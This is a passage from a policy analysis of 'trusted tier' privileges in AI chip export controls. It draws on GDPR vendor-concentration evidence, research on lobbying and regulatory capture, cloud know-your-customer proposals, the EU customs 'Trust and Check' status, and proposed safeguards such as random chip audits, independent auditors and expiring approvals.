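Because the tiers never operated, the best evidence on how compliance rules affect concentration comes from other industries. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. Websites use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. The GDPR made websites answerable for how these vendors handled personal data, so each extra vendor added legal risk.

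"Privacy and Market Concentration: Intended and Unintended Consequences of the GDPR" tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement of the EU's data protection law began. In the following week, use of vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration, measured by the sum of squared market shares, rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and from the growing share of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

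Enforcement began on the same date for everyone, and website owners could remove a vendor within hours, so it is hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change. But by the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels, except among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

Customers' behaviour is the part most likely to apply to AI compute. Websites chose large vendors because they seemed safer or were too useful to drop, although the law didn't favour them. A chip seller worried about the November 2026 limit on Chinese remote customers may likewise prefer Amazon to a new company it knows little about, even though the limit treats the two alike.

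The size and duration of the effect are less likely to carry over to compute. Websites can easily add back a vendor they dropped, but data-centre contracts last for years, so a customer that moves to a large provider may not come back soon. A tier would also add a formal advantage that the GDPR did not create. Both differences suggest a larger and longer effect for compute. But customers want more AI chips than the big companies can supply, which leaves room for smaller providers however cautious buyers are.

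### Studies of capture in AI policy

Research on regulatory capture in AI relies mostly on interviews and theory. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and co-authors (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information that officials need.

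Most of these experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews give less support to the fear that companies will use strict rules to keep out competitors. By their account, the repeal of the Diffusion Rule after protests from Oracle and Nvidia looks at least as much like capture as the rule itself. But the beliefs of 17 people, however informed, can't establish how often capture happens.

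Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) reach a similar view from theory in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, arguing that large technology companies can shape how officials define a problem as well as which solutions they consider. This describes VEU policy fairly well, since BIS has to learn from chipmakers and cloud companies how a data centre works. But almost any regulator of a technical industry depends on that industry for information, including regulators that write rules the industry hates.

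OpenSecrets, a non-profit group that compiles lobbying records, counted 458 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. Disclosures list the subjects lobbyists raised but not what they asked for, so we can't tell whether anyone sought a trusted tier. Companies' positions on the GAIN AI Act are better evidence because they concern a specific privilege.

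### Laboratories, cloud providers and countries

A tier would affect cloud companies directly, because they own the chips and would apply for the status. The 2025 rules would have been hardest on medium-sized operators that wanted more than the small-order limit but had no compliance department. The 2026 exemption instead separates cloud companies by nationality. CoreWeave qualifies despite being much smaller than Google, while a far richer Japanese or Singaporean conglomerate does not.

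A trusted tier for chip owners would affect AI laboratories less than the owners. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own nearly all of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The tier would therefore affect these laboratories through their cloud providers, and a new laboratory could rent from the same approved providers. Chips inside the United States need no export licence, so a tier would not have affected most of the computing power that American laboratories use.

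The cost of renting chips could still be a problem for start-ups. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, and thinks the most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a trusted tier left fewer eligible providers abroad, prices there would probably rise further, and start-ups have much less bargaining power than laboratories that contract for gigawatts at a time.

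The evidence of entrenchment is strongest for countries, because the Diffusion Rule deliberately set unequal limits on them. Unapproved buyers in a middle-tier country could have shared 50,000 H200s through 2027. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so these chips can be compared directly with Epoch AI's figures. They equal about 0.25 percent of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and 3 percent of what OpenAI alone was using. BIS had set even approved companies' limits about a year behind the leading developers, so a laboratory in India or Poland would have found it very hard to catch up using chips located in its own country.

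The market data can't yet show whether the headquarters exemption is having a similar effect. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips but not where they are, so nobody outside government can calculate American companies' share of the computing power in Malaysia or Thailand. BIS will soon be able to, because it receives monthly reports on chips going to American companies in the five countries and licence applications for chips going to everyone else.

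## Proposals for verified tiers and safeguards against capture

BIS's new monthly reports will show which American companies receive chips in the five countries, but not who then rents the chips. Since 2023, researchers and officials have tried to identify these renters by making cloud providers check their customers, as banks do.

### Making cloud providers check their customers

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers identify any customer about to use enough computing power to train a leading model. The provider would check the customer's registration, directors and owners, ask what the computing power was for, and report customers that matched official warning signs, such as unclear funding. They suggested starting at roughly the scale of GPT-4, which they thought had cost $50 million to train,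 so the duty would have reached only a few customers of a few rich providers. They preferred this to tighter limits on chip sales because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas officials can't recall an exported chip.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify facts about customers, and cut off customers that break the rules. Providers already have much of the information this requires. Billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long, and network traffic and chip activity help to show whether the customer was training a model or running one. A provider can't tell which data went into a model, or whether the developer tested it, without seeing the customer's code. Special hardware may eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else,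 but the technique was still unproven in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote. Under their scheme, a government could therefore learn who was building large models, but much less about how safely they were doing it.

Heim and colleagues expected little effect on competition, because they were concerned only with providers of large-scale infrastructure and workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That forecast depends on where officials set the threshold. The November 2026 limit on Chinese remote customers starts at about 760 H200s, which would cost about $13 million a year to rent at $2 per chip per hour. Many more providers have customers of that size.

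The American government proposed its own version in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any who trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

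The proposal included a trusted-entity privilege that would exempt a provider from the identity checks if it described its programme for preventing abuse and the Commerce Secretary found that the programme followed security best practice. Many companies had asked for such an exemption to avoid compliance costs. Other commenters opposed any exemption, because the purpose of the rule was to find out who was renting the servers.

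The opponents had a point. Although a good abuse programme can spot a customer that attacks other computers, a front company training a model looks like any other customer that pays its bills. The cloud exemption would also have made it harder for providers to meet their duty to report AI training under a separate presidential order, since they would struggle to report a foreign customer they had never identified. It would have removed the paperwork altogether, whereas CTPAT members get fewer inspections but still file paperwork for every shipment.

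BIS doesn't appear to have finalised this rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the rule's AI provisions in January 2025, and the AGORA policy database's entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

### What has happened to each proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has come closest to customer checks in its rules on chips for China. Its January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers of H200 or similar chips to screen their remote users. A qualified outside laboratory must also confirm the technical capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, according to the Federal Register. These conditions apply to each sale, however well BIS knows the buyer.

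BIS also planned a broader rule to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, calling the replacement a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, and the White House announced on 13 March that the rule had been withdrawn, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The November rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but did not create a new way to vet operators.

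| Proposal | Who would face checks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's identity checks | Customers training the largest models | Not adopted as proposed |
| Heim and colleagues' four roles for providers | Large cloud providers and their largest customers | Not adopted |
| American cloud identification rule, January 2024 | Foreign customers, unless the provider was exempt | Apparently never finished |
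| "Trusted United States person" in the GAIN AI Act | American companies sending chips to their own sites abroad | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025 |
| Conditions on chips for China, January 2026 | Buyers, remote users and every shipment | In force |
| Streamlined replacement for the Diffusion Rule | Not published | Withdrawn from review in March 2026 |
| Limit on Chinese remote customers, November 2026 | Data centres above a set amount of computing power | In force, open for comment |
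| Chip Security Act | Every controlled chip | Before Congress |

The two BIS rules in force cover shipments and quantities of computing power. None of the proposals that relied on approving companies in advance has become law.

### Europe's Trust and Check traders

By contrast, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026) rewrites the bloc's customs law and creates the "Trust and Check" status on top of the existing AEO scheme. Lawmakers adopted it on 16 September. It took legal effect on 21 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026).

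An AEO shows officials its procedures when it is reviewed. The Commission's original proposal, as described in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)258* (2023), would also require a Trust and Check trader to give officials access to the electronic systems that record its compliance and the movement of its goods. In return, the trader could delay paying duty and release goods on behalf of customs, without an officer acting, unless another law requires approval first. Officials would have to monitor each trader's compliance at least every three years.

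Negotiators settled the remaining points in March 2026, and the final text may differ in detail. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency debriefing on the outcome of the trilogue* (2026) records that the new EU Customs Authority can verify a trader's compliance together with national officials, and can recommend that a country suspend or revoke the trader's status. If the country does nothing, the Commission can set a deadline for it to act. The country still makes the final decision, as many governments had insisted. These powers partly address the auditors' complaint about lenient national authorities.

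Useful evidence on whether standing access to records improves conduct under this status is unlikely before the 2030s, because the rules take effect in stages. The new customs law generally applies from September 2027, a year after publication. Importers that sell online to European consumers must use the new central database, the EU Customs Data Hub, from 1 July 2028. Other firms can use it from 1 March 2031 and must do so by 1 March 2034, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

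Small firms may gain little from the new status. The law firm King & Spalding expects it to favour "a relatively small group" of well-organised, well-funded traders and to leave other businesses at a competitive disadvantage. This prediction fits the size threshold in the theory, because connecting a company's records to a customs system is mostly a fixed cost. The law keeps AEO status for firms that can't meet the requirements of the new one, and a later review will consider extending some of the simpler procedures more widely, according to Cyprus Mail's *Finance minister hails landmark deal to modernise European borders* (2026).

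A data centre would suit this kind of supervision better than a warehouse does. It already meters each customer's chip-hours for billing, so officials could receive the figures continuously instead of in a half-yearly report. If Megaspeed had supplied honest figures, officials could have seen at once how much computing power Alibaba's subsidiary was using. But the figures would not have helped if the company had falsified them, and they would not have revealed any chips it had sold and replaced with dummies. Customers might also object to a foreign government seeing how much computing power they rent, and the collected records would attract spies.

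The European status is also riskier than it sounds. When a trader releases its own goods, customs no longer has a routine point at which to open the container. Customs then depends on accurate records, and it can check those records only by still opening some containers.

### Benefits only after verification

This safeguard gives a firm lighter checks only after officials have visited it. Congress imposed a partial version on CTPAT in 2006, when it capped the benefits of unvalidated importers. Nobody has measured whether smuggling through members fell as a result, so the argument for the cap is simply that inspectors can't rely on security measures no one has seen.

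A visit to a new data centre before its chips arrive can check only the building, so officials could approve deliveries in stages. An operator that wanted 10,000 chips might receive 1,000 under an ordinary licence, pass a visit once they were running, and then get the other 9,000 without further licences. If officials took two months to arrange the visit, the operator could lose up to $26 million in rent on those 9,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour. Delay would hurt new entrants most, so they would need a firmer deadline than CTPAT's 90-day limit for reviewing applications, which applies only "where practicable".

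### A floor of random checks

Officials can promise to check a minimum share of approved firms at random, however good their records are. At a data centre, such checks can take little work. If an operator with 100,000 chips has secretly sold 1 percent of them, an inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The same sample gives about the same chance at a site with 10,000 chips, so an inspector needs little more time at a huge site than at a medium-sized one. If the operator has sold only 0.1 percent, the inspector would need to pick about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

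Inspectors would have to verify each randomly sampled chip's identity electronically, because a dummy server looks real from the outside. They could also choose customer accounts at random and trace who owns them.

The evidence that such a floor works in a trusted-trader programme is indirect. The airport and customs models support it, and enforcement experiments show that people comply more when they expect more frequent checks, but CBP has not published results from random inspections of members. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the American order on AI nor the European Union's proposed AI Act included a practical system of spot checks, and they thought governments would need more staff to run one.

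A random visit to a site abroad also needs the host government's consent, and VEU inspections in China stalled over this. Visits are no longer random if the host government chooses the date, so officials should agree on the terms of consent before the first chips ship.

### Published criteria for suspension

CBP has no written test for when a CTPAT member should lose its status, and GAO told it in January to write one. European lawmakers have now written a detailed scale of penalties, but it covers only distance sales, in which firms sell goods from outside the EU directly to consumers.

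The minimum penalty for a first systematic infringement is 1 to 4 percent of the value of the importer's imports in the previous year, rising to 3 to 6 percent for a second within six months. For an importer with €200 million of goods, those minimums would be €2 million to €8 million and €6 million to €12 million. After a third infringement, customs authorities have grounds to stop releasing any of the importer's goods for at least six months, and may restrict access to its website. The preamble agreed in March adds that such firms "should lose any trusted status".

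The law defines a systematic infringement as failures in a "sufficiently representative" share of a month's checks, but the Commission has not yet quantified that share. Auditors criticised the AEO rules for leaving "serious" undefined, and the new wording could cause the same problem if the Commission is slow to set a figure.

Written criteria don't help if officials never apply them. Egan and Heim describe how, between 1972 and 1985, American banks largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions while regulators didn't enforce it. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

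Published limits can also weaken compliance, because a company that knows it will lose its status at the tenth breach may not worry much about the first nine. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing the factors they consider, setting a firm limit only for the worst offences, and publishing their reasons whenever a member with repeated breaches keeps its status.

Officials need a penalty they would be willing to use against a very large operator. BIS could block new chips while letting the site run the ones it has. It planned something similar in 2025 for the Korean and Taiwanese plants in China, though not as a punishment. An operator that can't replace its chips soon falls behind its competitors, so the penalty could hurt it a great deal without immediately harming its customers.

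### Duties that follow the computing power

A government can base a company's duties on its size or on the amount of computing power involved. The 2024 cloud proposal would have considered a provider's size, complexity and risk. Considering size seems fair to small firms, but it might have meant lighter checks for Megaspeed in 2023, just before its orders ran into billions of dollars.

The November 2026 limit is based on computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that the control still applies when another company has built the chips into its own product, and that it binds later holders, including firms that played no part in the original export. The threshold is the same for start-ups and large companies. This is the best available protection against rules that entrench large companies, because a company with 500 chips has no duty under the limit and so needs no privilege to avoid one.

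Customers can still split their orders among providers. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers have avoided this by splitting large sums across days or branches. Similarly, a developer could train a model in three stages at three cloud companies, so that no company saw the total. Heim and colleagues suggest also monitoring the rate of use, since each provider would still see a cluster large enough to train a leading model. This doesn't help against customers who rent small clusters for many separate jobs. Providers could catch some of them by comparing customer lists, but Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict what rivals can share, so a government would have to collect the lists or explicitly permit the sharing.

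Officials also need to update a threshold regularly as chips and training methods improve, or the duty will gradually reach ordinary businesses. But if they raise it after every complaint, they may be letting the largest providers set the rule.

### Cheaper audits for small entrants

A government could pay for a small firm's first audit, or let several firms share one. If half of a $3 million security assessment covers guards, walls and alarms, ten small operators renting halls in the same building could split that half and pay $1.65 million each. For a company buying just over 1,700 chips, the cost of the assessment would fall from about 6 percent to 3 percent of its spending on chips.

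A full subsidy would not be expensive by the industry's standards. Paying for 50 small operators would cost $150 million. That is $30 a chip on sales of five million chips, or 0.1 percent of a $30,000 price.

CTPAT partly tests whether subsidised audits help small firms join, because CBP validates members for free. GAO puts the programme's budget at $40.5 million a year, about $3,700 per member. Few small importers seem to have joined, so the price of validation was evidently not the main obstacle. Subsidised audits would probably help more with AI compute if the assessment is a large part of the cost of joining, but no one has tried them there.

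A subsidy also makes verification cheaper for front companies. Officials could reduce this risk by paying for the audit but not the security measures, and only after the firm has disclosed its owners.

CBP is also testing CTPAT membership for logistics companies that own no trucks or warehouses, under the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Pilot Program Act of 2023. These firms arrange transport for others, so a specialist who visits one sees little beyond an office and computers. The specialist has to judge how the firm chooses its subcontractors and whether its records are accurate. Logistics providers of all kinds make up about 1 percent of members or less, and CBP doesn't seem to have published any results from the pilot.

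AI compute also has firms with few assets of their own, such as cloud resellers and operators that run investors' chips. The Diffusion Rule would have put them at a disadvantage because it vetted owners as well as operators. If CBP finds a reliable way to judge firms with few assets, BIS could copy it. But much of the chip smuggling that prosecutors have alleged involves such intermediaries, so admitting more of them calls for more random checks than usual.

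### Auditors the firm doesn't choose

An auditor that depends on the audited company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Diffusion Rule would have required independent assessors, but the operator would have hired them. CTPAT has a similar arrangement for sea carriers, which must have outside auditors check the security of ships on high-risk routes at least five times a year.

The best evidence on safeguards against capture comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other staff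 repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

Officials could copy all three changes for data centres. The main difficulty is finding enough qualified auditors, because few firms can assess a FedRAMP High site and the large cloud companies already employ many of those firms as consultants. Auditing a data centre may also be harder than measuring smoke, since the auditor has to judge whether a customer list is complete.

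Independence also matters for cloud providers if officials rely on them to check AI developers. Google is both a provider and a developer, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong reasons to agree on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly limits on the partnerships. The companies with the strongest claim to trusted status as guardians of chips are therefore poorly suited to be the only check on their own laboratories.

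### Expiry dates and public membership data

If approvals expire, an official must decide to renew each one, so a member with dozens of incidents can't keep its status just because no one decided to withdraw it.

Shorter terms take more staff time. CBP must revalidate about 11,000 members at least every four years. That is about 2,750 a year, or more than 17 for each of the trusted-trader programme's 157 employees, including those at headquarters. Yearly renewal with a visit would raise that to 70. A reasonable compromise would let operators keep running the chips they have, while their right to receive new ones would expire every three years or so.

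Public data would make capture and entrenchment easier to detect. An agency could publish how many firms of each size applied, how long they waited, how many it refused, and how many lost their status and why. Researchers could have used such figures to answer many of the questions that the CTPAT and AEO records leave open. The EU's reform goes partway by requiring national authorities to record each customs penalty and the reason for it in the Data Hub, where the EU Customs Authority can see them, though researchers may not get the same access.

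Publishing members' names helps small firms show they are trustworthy, as the Chinese tax ratings did, but it also lets smugglers see which companies to infiltrate. Addresses are the hardest case because outsiders can use them to spot problems, as with the Beijing warehouse, but an operator guarding valuable model weights has good reason to keep its location secret. Auditors and congressional committees could receive the addresses instead.

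### The case for having no tiers

There is a good argument that governments don't need to grant the privilege these safeguards are meant to fix. Smuggling depends on particular people and shipments, and a company's reputation is a poor guide to either. MSC's crew and Supermicro's accused staff worked for well-known firms. If every shipment and chip faces the same rules, smugglers gain nothing by infiltrating an approved firm, and companies have no list to lobby their way onto. The January 2026 laboratory review and the November limit on remote customers already work this way, and location checks would treat every chip alike.

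The usual reply is that there are too few inspectors to check everyone equally. This is a strong argument in customs, where programme members account for about half of imports by value.

The case for moving inspections away from trusted firms is much weaker for data centres than for customs, because a few companies own most of the chips. Suppose 200 large sites hold 80 percent of the chips, 1,800 small sites hold the rest, and officials can make 400 visits a year. If they visited both groups at the same rate, they would make 40 visits to large sites and 360 to small ones. Cutting visits to large sites to two a year would raise the rate at small sites only from 20 to 22 percent, and officials would lose nearly all their oversight of the sites that hold 80 percent of the chips.

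The saving on licences may not be large either. The first five validated firms in China had together used about 30 licences a year, so approving them spared BIS about 30 decisions a year. The firms gained speed and certainty, which can be very valuable, but BIS saved little staff time. A worldwide licence requirement like the Diffusion Rule's would have produced many more applications, so exempting regular buyers would have saved more.

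Equal rules can still entrench large companies. If every data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, a start-up with 500 chips would face the same $3 million bill as Microsoft, and would be worse off than under a tiered system that exempted small orders. Equal rules protect small firms only when compliance is cheap, as it might be for a location check. Customer checks are expensive because a person has to find out, for example, who owns a shell company in Singapore, which a chip cannot do.
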